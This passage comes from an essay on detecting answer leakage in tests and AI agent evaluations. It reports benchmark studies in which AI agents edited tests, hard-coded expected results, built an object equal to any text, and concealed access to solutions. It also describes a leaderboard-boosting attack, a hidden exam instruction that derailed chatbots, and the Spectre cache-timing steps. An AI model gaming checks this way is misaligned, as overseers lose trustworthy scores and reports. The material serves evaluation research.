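The bound also covers partial marks and subjects with some ability, as long as the evaluator counts only information the subject didn't already have. A subject who can narrow every question to two options would average 50 without a leak. One more bit per question would identify the right answer, so 100 bits could raise the average to 100, while a subject with no knowledge would need all 200. That gain of 50 percentage points is within the bound for 100 bits, which is 59.

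The same calculation applies when nobody reads the key. A company could test 20 versions of a system and publish only the best score. Its choice of version carries at most log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, of information about the key. On a 100-question test, the bound limits the gain to 12 marks. If all 20 versions guessed blindly, the best would score about eight marks above the average. Russo and Zou show that their bound becomes nearly exact when someone picks the largest of very many independent, normally distributed results.

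### Scores as a channel

An evaluator who reports a score tells the subject something about the answer key. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so one exact score carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. A blind guesser would learn less, about 4.2 bits on average, because most of its scores would fall close to 25. Smith gives the similar example of an election, where publishing the number of votes for one candidate leaks a little about how each person voted.

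One score reveals little, but a subject who can submit many times could recover the whole key. The subject starts by answering A to everything, then changes question 1 to B. If the score rises, the answer is B. If it falls, the answer is A. If it stays the same, the subject tries C. The answer is C if the score then rises and D if it doesn't. Each question takes at most two changes, so the subject needs at most 201 submissions to learn all 100 answers.

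This matters for machine-learning competitions, such as those hosted by the company Kaggle. Participants submit predictions for test cases whose correct labels are secret. The organiser scores the predictions on some of the cases for a public leaderboard and uses the rest for the final ranking. Participants can use each public score to adjust their next submission, and may end up fitting the secret labels instead of improving their method.

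*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at prediction. On a test with two possible labels, the attacker submits many random sets of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set matches the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions would produce a set that scores about 57% on 4,000 cases.

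Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public cases and 8,000 others. The public score rose well above 50%, while accuracy on the other cases stayed at chance. The attack inflates the public score roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size, such as five percentage points. If a submission beats the previous best by more than that, the organiser reports its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again.

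The Ladder limits leakage because a score can rise only so many times. With steps of five percentage points, it can rise about 20 times between 0 and 100%. To reconstruct everything the participant has seen, someone would need only a list of the submissions that produced a rise and the score reported for each. For t submissions and a step size of η, Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most

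(1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η)

bits. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.05, that is about 358 bits. On a test of 10,000 cases, 1,000 exact scores could carry up to 13,300 bits. By Russo and Zou's bound, the Ladder would limit the expected inflation to about 11 percentage points, while the limit for exact scores would be 68 points, too high to be much use.

Rounding the scores matters less than limiting how often they change. Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that reports precise scores and sets the step size by testing statistically whether the new submission is better than the old one. They call this use of the test mainly heuristic because its usual assumptions fail once participants have adapted to earlier scores.

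They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with only small changes among the top ten. But the original competition had shown little inflation. A participant who only checks whether a new method clearly beats the old one already uses the leaderboard much as the Ladder would. The experiment shows that the Ladder did little harm to an honest competition, and the evidence that it resists abuse comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

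The Ladder's limit also depends on counting participants correctly. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses the case where one person opens several accounts, and finds that the number of test cases needed to keep the error below a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so that the organiser doesn't have to know who owns which account.

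### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a similar defence for analysts who have their own training data and want to check their findings against a hidden set, called a holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares an analyst's result on the two sets. If the results are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already had, so the analyst learns only that the holdout result is close to it. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

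They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 variables and a random label, so no method could predict the labels of new records more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a model. When checked on the same holdout, the model appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%, within the chosen threshold of four percentage points.

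An analyst can ask many questions this way because expected answers carry little information. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, that answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. A thousand unrestricted yes-or-no answers could carry 1,000 bits. If the algorithm stops at the fifth failure, only about eight trillion sequences of answers are possible, which is 43 bits.

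Both defences can hinder honest users. Someone whose new method is slightly better may learn nothing from the Ladder, and an analyst who uses up Thresholdout's budget needs fresh data. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving each subject one attempt and reporting no score until everyone has finished, but the developers then get no help finding out what went wrong.

### What the evaluator has to measure

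When several channels are open, the evaluator has to add up the information they carry. Dwork and colleagues prove that their limits add in this way, even if the analyst uses the result of one step to choose the next question. A subject who gets one exact score and hears that C is the most common answer has therefore received at most 8.7 bits.

A mistake about any one channel makes the total wrong. If a results page shows which of the 100 questions the subject got right, as well as the score, it can carry 100 bits instead of 6.7. The scoring program's running time or a second account may also reveal something. The evaluator has to count everything the subject could observe, including details that nobody considered part of the score.

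This calculation cannot reveal a channel missing from the list. If an evaluator correctly shows that the listed channels carry at most ten bits, a score of 50 is very unlikely to come from leakage through those channels. It could still come from leakage through an unlisted one, because the whole key takes up only 200 bits and a forgotten file with 25 characters of text could hold it.

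## Can leakage be found without knowing the channel?

An evaluator who suspects that the channel list is incomplete can look for the effects of a leak instead of its route. If a subject matches the answer key on a question that has no correct answer, or repeats a mistake found only in the key, that is evidence of a leak, even if nobody knows how the information got through. These checks can catch leaks through unlisted channels, but each one misses some kinds of leak.

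### Questions with no honest answer

Suppose an evaluator adds ten questions about towns that don't exist to a four-option multiple-choice test and picks the "correct" option for each at random. A guesser gets 2.5 right on average and gets eight or more about once in 2,400 attempts, so a subject who scores eight has very probably seen the key. But ten questions are too few to expose a small leak, because someone who has seen only a third of the key would average five, and a guesser scores five or more about 8% of the time.

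*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applied this idea to AI agents. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, it added a copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the program would have to return two different results for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them to prioritize the description and leave the tests alone.

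An automatically altered test may still be possible to pass, so the researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on both the original fix and the unrepaired code, and dropped any test that either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The final collection had 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, with a one-off and a conflicting version of each task. The researchers did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they came without standard solutions.

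GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. A pass could mean leakage, as when an agent took the answer from the test file and wrote a special case returning 3, or gaming the grader, as when an agent edited the test. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

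When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass on an "impossible" task may not be the result of a leak.

The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% under stricter instructions to stop and report flawed tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving it a way to hand the problem to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from the 76% that three-quarters of GPT-5's ordinary passes are suspect, especially since the agent can often succeed honestly on an ordinary task.

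These models all date from 2025. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer agents, including ones running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a prediction task whose labels were assigned at random, with even odds, so no method can beat 50% on new cases. The file of public test cases included the correct labels, which the agents were allowed to use only through the scoring program. Two AI judges classified an average of 16.3% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing the intended task. The judges disagreed considerably, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%, and they didn't count runs in which the agent read the labels but submitted a program that didn't use them.

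The score alone would not have shown whether answers had leaked in these cases. The smallest version of the task had 20 public test cases, and blind guessing gets 65% or more of them right about 13% of the time.

Impossible tasks don't detect leaks of the original answers, because an agent that finds the real fix online, in the project's history or in its own memory will fail the altered test and look honest. To catch such an agent, the evaluator needs a task that only someone who had seen the real fix could pass, like those that prompted OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

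### Writing a fresh test

Another approach is to write a second test of the same ability and compare the subject's scores on the two. If the subject knew the answers to the first test but lacks the ability, it should score lower on the second.

*‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students at Brown University a closed-book exam to take at home. They averaged 96, and 40 of them got full marks. Previous classes had averaged between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder. He then held the final exam in person, and the average was 48, the lowest in the course's history.

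The change in who took the exams can't explain much of the fall in the average. Between the two exams, 27 students dropped the course, 22 of whom had scored 100 at home. Even if all 27 had scored 100, the 59 who stayed must have averaged at least 93 on the first exam.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the final, which was a different exam, was harder. The setting had also changed. Serrano had chosen a take-home exam because some students were too traumatised by a recent shooting on campus to return to a classroom, and they may have done worse in one. The students' answers were better evidence of cheating. When Serrano's graders put the questions to ChatGPT, it produced a convoluted argument for a problem with a much simpler proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of the students' papers.

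An evaluator can allow for a difference in difficulty by giving both tests to a subject who couldn't have benefited from the leak. Suppose an AI model scores 80 on the old test and 65 on the new one, while an earlier model, trained before the old test was published, scores 60 and 55. The new test seems to be about five points harder, so leakage would account for the other ten points of the first model's drop. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which may not be true if one is much more capable.

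Comparing scores on an old test and a fresh one can't reveal a channel that leaks the answers to both. If the invigilator leans forward at the right option, or the harness leaves each test's answers in a shared cache, the subject will do equally well on both tests.

### Baited data

Prasad and colleagues combined a fresh test with leaks that they had planted themselves. In one of their tasks, an agent writes a program to predict a number for each case from 50 measurements. The cases come in groups, such as readings from the same device, and the number to predict is

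learnable part + group's own offset + random noise.

A program can't infer the offset from the measurements. But the same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so it can average a group's known values and use the result to predict that group's other cases. This lowers the error on the public test but fails on a hidden test made up of new groups, where only the learnable part can be predicted. A second task has a similar leak because its training data contains near-copies of the test cases.

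The judges classified 82.5% of runs on the group task and 72.5% on the near-copies task as reward hacking. Across all three tasks, including the coin flips, the rate was 57.1%, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the two tasks with planted leaks, the median increase in error on the hidden test was 1.005 for runs judged to be hacking and 0.012 for the others, but this agreement partly reflects the fact that the judges had seen the hidden scores.

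Many of the remaining runs also did slightly worse on the hidden test, as expected after any attempt to optimise a public score. A small drop is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

Unclear instructions probably account for only a small part of the reward hacking. The rate was 54.0% when the researchers added a rule against leakage and overlapping groups, compared with 60.2% without it. Some of these agents may still have been doing what they were asked. The basic instructions told them to get the lowest error on the public test and didn't mention that the hidden cases would come from new groups. Averaging a device's past readings is a sensible method if the same devices will turn up again. The judges' instructions also counted ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if the result failed on the hidden test, so the overall figure of 57.1% is not a rate of deliberate cheating.

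Bait can reveal whether an agent uses the channel that contains it. An agent that ignores the bait may still be getting answers some other way.

### Marked text

Evaluators can also mark the test material and look for the mark in a model's output. Canary strings, which help developers filter their training data, can serve as this mark. A model that reproduces one has probably seen the test files or a copy.

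*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a 28-character canary. Its maintainers search each submitted transcript for the exact string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. They then look for near matches, because a model may remember the string imperfectly. To score a stretch of text, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the canary, divide by the length of the longer string, and subtract the result from 1. A copy with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96.

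The same canary appears in the public files and on every question in an unpublished set. If a model reproduces it and the model's developers never had access to the public files, the maintainers would conclude that the unpublished questions have leaked. But they may not be able to tell whether the developers had access, especially if other websites have copied the public files. A different canary for the unpublished set would give clearer evidence.

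Canaries don't work against a developer who deliberately trains on the test, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, since the developer can delete the string first. An honest developer may also collect a copy that lacks the string, like some of the copies Han and colleagues found.

A mark in the wording is harder to remove. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), researchers reworded the questions of existing benchmarks so that the choice of words carried a hidden statistical pattern. On one benchmark, existing models scored about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals. The researchers then trained small models on the marked questions and looked for traces of the pattern in the models' predictions. This test gives a p-value, the probability of finding a trace at least that strong in a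 model that had never seen the questions. A thorough paraphrase could still weaken the pattern, and the method can't help with a test that was public before it was marked.

Neither mark shows how much the exposure raised a score. Both also miss a leak that carries only the answers, such as a list of option letters, because the marked text never reaches the subject.

### Planted wrong answers

A planted wrong answer can show that a test-taker used a leaked answer as well as saw it. Garret Merriam, a philosopher at Sacramento State University, found one of his old exams on the study website Quizlet and had it taken down. He then uploaded a copy of his final exam with wrong answers, most of them obviously wrong to anyone who had paid attention in class. *Am I the unethical one?* (Daily Nous, 2023) gives his account.

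Merriam's 96 students took an exam that shared 45 questions with the planted one. He suspected anyone who gave at least 19 of the 45 planted answers, and 40 students did. About two-thirds of them confessed, some after first denying it. The method works because a wrong answer that matches the planted one is hard to attribute to the student's own knowledge. The conflicting pictures in the tests of facilitated typing work for the same reason.

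Other teachers have set similar traps. At Princeton, a teaching assistant posted a false solution on the homework site Slader, and at least 21 students handed it in, according to The College Fix's *Princeton TA catches student cheaters by laying trap on online cheat sheet*. In 2026 a history professor at Alcorn State University hid an instruction in his exam that made chatbots write nonsense. Notebookcheck's *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm* puts the number caught at 31 in its headline and 32 in the article.

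Planting an answer also changes what is being measured. One commentator on Merriam's account, the philosopher Douglas Portmore, argued that fewer students would have cheated if Merriam had merely removed the old exam. Some of the 40 suspects might have found no key to use if he had not uploaded one.

The method misses students who copied from a friend or another website. It also misses anyone who found the planted key, noticed that the answers were wrong and ignored them.

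### Copying indices and false alarms

Merriam's threshold of 19 is a simple copying index. He calculated that a student would reach it by coincidence about one time in 100. This is consistent with a one-in-four chance of matching each planted answer, since a student would then match 19 or more of the 45 about once in 118 attempts. In a class of 96 honest students, the index would falsely flag about one.

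Since the threshold flagged 40 students, nearly all the matches must have another explanation. Merriam was considering whether one student close to the threshold might be innocent. If the same threshold had flagged only two students, the result would be much less convincing, because one of them might well be a false alarm.

The calculation also assumes a one-in-four chance of matching each planted answer. The real chance is probably lower for most of the class, because a good student would rarely choose an obviously wrong answer. But a weak student who shared the misunderstandings behind the planted answers, and had a one-in-three chance of matching each, would get at least 19 matches about 13% of the time. The assumption matters less for extreme scores. Merriam put the chance of coincidence for the other students who hadn't confessed at one in a billion or less, which requires about 31 matches.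 Even the weak student would get that many less than once in 800,000 attempts.

Examiners who haven't planted anything can compare students' answers. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* applied a version of Angoff's A index to 7,403 exams at the University of Porto. The index uses two students' scores to predict how many correct answers they should have in common, and flags pairs that share far more.

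This involves a very large number of comparisons. The average course had 247 students, which makes 30,381 pairs, so a threshold of one in 100 would flag about 300 innocent pairs. The researchers used the Šidák correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each pair to limit the chance of any false alarm at all. To keep that chance at 5% over m independent comparisons, the threshold for each is

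1 − 0.95^(1/m),

or about one in 590,000 for a course of this size. A threshold that strict will miss pairs who copied only a few answers. The index also misses a complete leak. If two students both have the entire key and score 100%, they share every correct answer, but so would any two students with perfect scores.

Other methods look for students who knew some questions in advance. They usually compare a student's results on new questions with results on questions from earlier exams, which may have circulated. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes McLeod's index, which updates the probability of cheating after each answer, according to how well the answer fits the student's apparent ability. On a test with 15 compromised questions out of 28, the index flagged 80% of the students who had seen them and cleared 97% of the others.

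If 20 of 1,000 students had seen the questions, the index would flag 16 of them and about 29 others, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged students would be innocent. An examiner can reasonably use such a result to decide whose exam to look at more closely, but not to fail anyone.

These methods need some questions that haven't leaked. If a student has seen the whole exam, there is nothing to compare. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* adds that examiners may not know which questions have circulated, and that a student who has seen a question may not benefit from it.

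### Reviewing transcripts with AI models

An AI agent's transcript contains much more than a student's answer sheet, but may be too long for people to read. Mohl and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for AI scanners to look for four kinds of flaw, one of which was access to the answers. A scanner can work from a description of what a leak looks like, without a list of channels. The scanners used the severity scale described earlier, with 0 for no evidence. For access to answers, a 2 meant the agent could reach forbidden material, such as a solution, but not enough to pass, and a 3 meant it got the answer and passed as a result.

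The researchers counted both of these grades as leaks. They ran two scanners, based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,081 transcripts from five benchmarks, and had people grade 333 of them. When a flag from either scanner counted, the pair caught 75% of the leaks (sensitivity) and cleared 80% of the clean transcripts (specificity). Requiring broad agreement between the scanners raised specificity to 96% but lowered sensitivity to 39%.

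Only 37% of the transcripts that either scanner flagged contained a leak. These figures imply that about 135 in every 1,000 transcripts had leaks, of which the scanners would catch 101 and miss 34. They would also falsely flag 173 others. If only ten in 1,000 had leaks, the scanners would catch seven or eight and still raise nearly 200 false alarms, so a person has to check the flags. Some mistakes came from misunderstanding the task. In a customer-service test, for example, GPT-5.4 treated an ordinary exchange about an order number as a leaked answer.

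The plot labels that GPT-5.4 read from a script came from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research by running its code. The scanners helped the researchers find that, in both the easy and medium versions, the answer often appeared in the plotting code or a results file. To their knowledge, nobody had reported this before. They also found bug reports in SWE-bench Verified that spelled out the entire fix, including the files to change, although they considered this arguably allowable.

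The sensitivity of 0.75 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.88. It also depends on human graders, who could see the scanners' verdicts and may have been influenced by them.

Impossible tasks provide a better check, because nearly every pass is known to be illegitimate. Zhong and colleagues had AI models review passing transcripts from ImpossibleBench. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. One reviewer accepted an agent's explanation that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using it. CAISI found that its own reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solutions.

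Reviewers can't find a leak that leaves no trace in the transcript. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct solution and told them not to reveal that they had it. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agents had the solution. Many of the agents did the work in good faith anyway, and some failed with their own solutions. A clean transcript may therefore mean that the agent had no answer, didn't use the one it had, or used it without comment.

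### How many clean transcripts are enough?

To rule out a leak rate of 5%, Mohl and colleagues call for about 75 clean transcripts from a human reviewer assumed to catch 80% of leaks, or 120 from a scanner assumed to catch half. Both figures follow from a general formula. Let p be the share of transcripts that contain a visible leak, and s the reviewer's sensitivity. The chance that a given transcript contains a leak and the reviewer catches it is sp. The chance that this doesn't happen in any of n independent transcripts is

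(1 − sp)ⁿ.

To rule out a leak rate of p with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp).

This gives 74 and 119 transcripts for the two cases above, and the table adds other leak rates and a perfect reviewer.

| Leak rate to rule out | Reviewer catches every leak | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
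| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

For low rates, n is roughly 3/(sp), so halving the rate to be ruled out doubles the number of transcripts needed. For a rate of 2.5%, Mohl and colleagues give samples of 99 with a perfect reviewer and 199 with one who catches half, but by the formula those samples are only large enough to rule out a rate of 3%.

The sensitivities of 80% and 50% are assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 caught an estimated 42% of leaks, and at that sensitivity the evaluator would need 142 transcripts instead of 119. With both scanners combined, sensitivity is 75% and 79 transcripts would be enough, but about 16 of them would probably be false alarms that a person would have to check. The rule also assumes that people correctly dismiss every false alarm.

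The transcripts have to be independent too. Suppose the evaluator reads five attempts at each of 15 tasks, and leaks affect 5% of tasks but appear in every attempt at those tasks. The 75 transcripts give only 15 independent chances to find a leak, and even a perfect reviewer would find nothing 46% of the time. The result also applies only to the model that produced the transcripts, since another model might open a file that this one ignored.

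## How would an evaluator know that the list is complete?

An evaluator can close every channel on the list, search the transcripts, find nothing, and still have missed a leak through a channel that isn't on the list. Psychologists have found that people reading an incomplete list notice very little of what is missing.

### A diagram with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment with one for a car that fails to start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the method. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". One group of 93 college students saw the full tree, and two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the six main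 branches removed.

The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned them that the main categories probably didn't cover everything.

Students with the full tree attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other", but they attributed 14%. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

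| Who took part, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | If they forgot the missing branches entirely | If they allowed for them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

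The estimates had to add up to 100, so someone who forgot the missing branches would still raise "other" a little, along with everything else on the page. The first group of students did almost exactly this, and the fourth column allows for it.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That description is harsh, since the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow for those branches fully. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the comparison is rough. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't allow enough for what was missing.

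In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An evaluator who reads a short list of channels may similarly think that leakage of any kind is unlikely.

### Why people overlook the gaps

The usual explanation is availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and causes that aren't on the page don't come to mind. Other explanations make the students' answers look more reasonable. With no ignition branch, a student might count a worn spark plug as an engine problem, so it would be correct to assign some of the missing share to another branch. Students might also have trusted the researchers to list the main causes.

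Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed people thinking up causes and sorting them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust in the tree's designers explained none of the effect.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. Its five studies found this bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject being judged. The paper argues that earlier explanations can't fully account for the bias, but starting from equal shares can't fully account for the car results either. On a tree with four categories, "other" would start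 at 25%, and anyone who moved part of the way towards 46.8% would end up above 25%. All three groups with shortened trees ended up below 25%, so they must also have thought too little about the missing causes.

A recent replication gives qualified support to the idea of equal shares. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) asked 603 Americans questions such as how likely Sunday is to be next week's hottest day. People's answers tend towards 50% when the wording suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hotter than every other day, or it isn't) and towards one in seven when it suggests seven possible days. Most of the original findings held up, but the effects were weaker, and an experiment in which people chose between gambles gave no consistent support.

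The wording of the question could affect an evaluator's estimate in the same way. An evaluator might answer about a half when asked "Have we missed a leak?", but about one in 13 for the last option when asked "Did the answers leak through one of these 12 channels, or some other?" Both numbers come from how many answers the question offers, not from anything the evaluator knows about the test.

*Support Theory* (1994) adds that people give a possibility a higher probability when someone spells out what it includes. "Some other channel" will therefore seem less likely than "an error message, a cached file or some other channel", although the two mean the same thing. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing "other" into kinds before estimating its probability, though this may overcorrect. It also helps if reviewers write their own lists before seeing the evaluator's, so that its omissions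 don't influence theirs.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks scientists face a similar problem. His *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) examines eliminative inference, which means drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors (Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*). The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked about such arguments, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

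Stanford bases his answer on the history of science. Eliminating rivals is a reliable way to reach a theory only if scientists have considered all the plausible rivals. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theory they accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body combined to form its offspring. He didn't consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious rivals to their own fundamental theories.

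The inference from a high score to ability has the same form, with leaks as the rival explanations. It is less clear whether Stanford's conclusion carries over. He accepts that elimination often works in everyday life, where people can usually think of the plausible alternatives, and *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear where his argument applies. A test of an AI agent runs on a particular machine with a known set of files and connections, whereas nobody has a comparable list of possible theories of heredity.

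Many overlooked channels would carry too little information to explain a high score, so an evaluator can miss several of them and still reach the right conclusion. Stanford's overlooked theories were stronger rivals, because they would have explained the evidence about as well as the accepted ones.

Past leaks give the argument some support. Stumpf expected to find that von Osten was whispering, but the horse was watching his head. Poolside's engineers removed the fixes from the project history, and their agents went looking for them on the web. These cases are a biased sample, though, because people write about lists that turned out to be incomplete and rarely about complete ones, which are hard to recognise anyway.

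### Complete for the model, incomplete for the machine

A defender of channel lists can reply that a computer system, unlike the space of scientific theories, can be searched completely. If an evaluator's description of the system has 30 shared attributes and 12 operations, a shared resource matrix has 360 cells, and an analyst can check every one. A noninterference proof goes further and covers every possible sequence of operations. If the analyst makes no mistakes, no channel in the description goes unexamined.

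This kind of completeness is relative to a model. It is useful, but the subject takes the test on a real machine, which has properties the model leaves out.

Processor timing leaks are a good example. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of weaknesses in processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, and a programmer who relies on the manual can treat those instructions as if they had never run. But the data they fetched may stay in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.

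An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. The attacker trains the processor to guess wrongly, so that it runs instructions early that read a secret byte. A byte has 256 possible values.
2. The same instructions use that value to choose one of 256 entries in a table and fetch it, which leaves the entry in the cache.
3. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry. The fastest one is already in the cache, and its position in the table gives the value of the secret byte.

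An analyst who built a matrix from the processor's manual would have had rows for its memory and registers (the small stores that hold the values it is working on), but none for the traces left in the cache by instructions that the processor ran and then discarded. Checking every cell would not have revealed the leak. Security researchers had known for years that caches could leak information through timing, but they had overlooked the effects of these discarded instructions.

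Physical systems can have the same problem. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were meant to be independent. Slovic and colleagues recount that the systems' control cables were not kept apart, and a single fire damaged all five. An engineer who carefully checked a diagram of what each system did would still have seen five separate systems.

The evaluator can add timing or cable positions to the model and analyse it again, but the new model will leave out something else, such as power consumption or heat. Stanford's worry therefore applies to the choice of what goes into the model, but hardly to an exhaustive search of that model.

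An evaluator can find some omissions without guessing what they are. The evaluator prepares the test many times with one answer key and many times with another, then compares everything the subject could observe, including how long each operation takes. If the two sets differ by more than the runs within each set do, something that depends on the answers is reaching the subject, even if the list doesn't include it. This check can only find leaks that show up in what the evaluator records, so a log of file contents would not have revealed Spectre, which leaks data through differences in memory access time.

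### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An evaluator can try to estimate how complete a list of channels is with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many animals there are without seeing them all. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

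Suppose two reviewers examine a test separately. The first finds 12 channels and the second finds ten, of which eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the channels, her ten imply a total of 15. In general,

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both lists,

which here is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Between them, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different channels, so they probably missed one.

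With lists this short, a small change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If only six channels had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20, four more than the 16 the reviewers found. The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. One reviewer may write "the internet" where the other lists five websites, and someone has to decide whether that is one match, five or none.

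The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the reviewers work independently and every channel is equally easy to find. Suppose the test has 25 channels, 15 of familiar kinds and 10 that neither reviewer would ever think of. If the first reviewer finds 12 of the familiar channels and the second finds 10, their lists will have 8 in common on average. The lists look the same as before and the estimate is still 15, but the reviewers have missed 11 channels instead of one. The formula estimates only the number of channels that these reviewers could find.

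The estimate will also be too low if some channels are merely harder to find than others, because both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones and their lists will overlap too much. It will be too high if the reviewers divide the work. If one checks the files and the other the network, their lists may have only two channels in common, and the formula gives a total of 60.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program. No published study appears to apply it to channels in a controlled test. Mohl and colleagues' results for their two AI scanners allow a rough trial, although the scanners looked for individual leaks in transcripts, not kinds of channel.

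For every 100 leaks that the human graders identified, one scanner caught about 70, the other caught about 42, and together they caught 75, so about 37 leaks must have been caught by both. An evaluator who had only the scanners' results, after removing false alarms, would estimate the total as 70 × 42 ÷ 37, or about 79, and conclude that the scanners had missed four or five leaks. They had actually missed at least 25. The estimate was too low because it assumes that the scanners are independent, and independent scanners with the same catch rates would have had only about 29 leaks in common.

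An evaluator should treat the capture-recapture estimate as a likely minimum, unless the reviewers divided the work. An estimate well above the number of channels already found is a good reason to keep looking, but one close to that number is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Reviewers with different training, such as a security engineer and a psychologist, are less likely to overlook the same channels, while two copies of the same AI model may be little better than one.

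### How an unlisted leak affects belief

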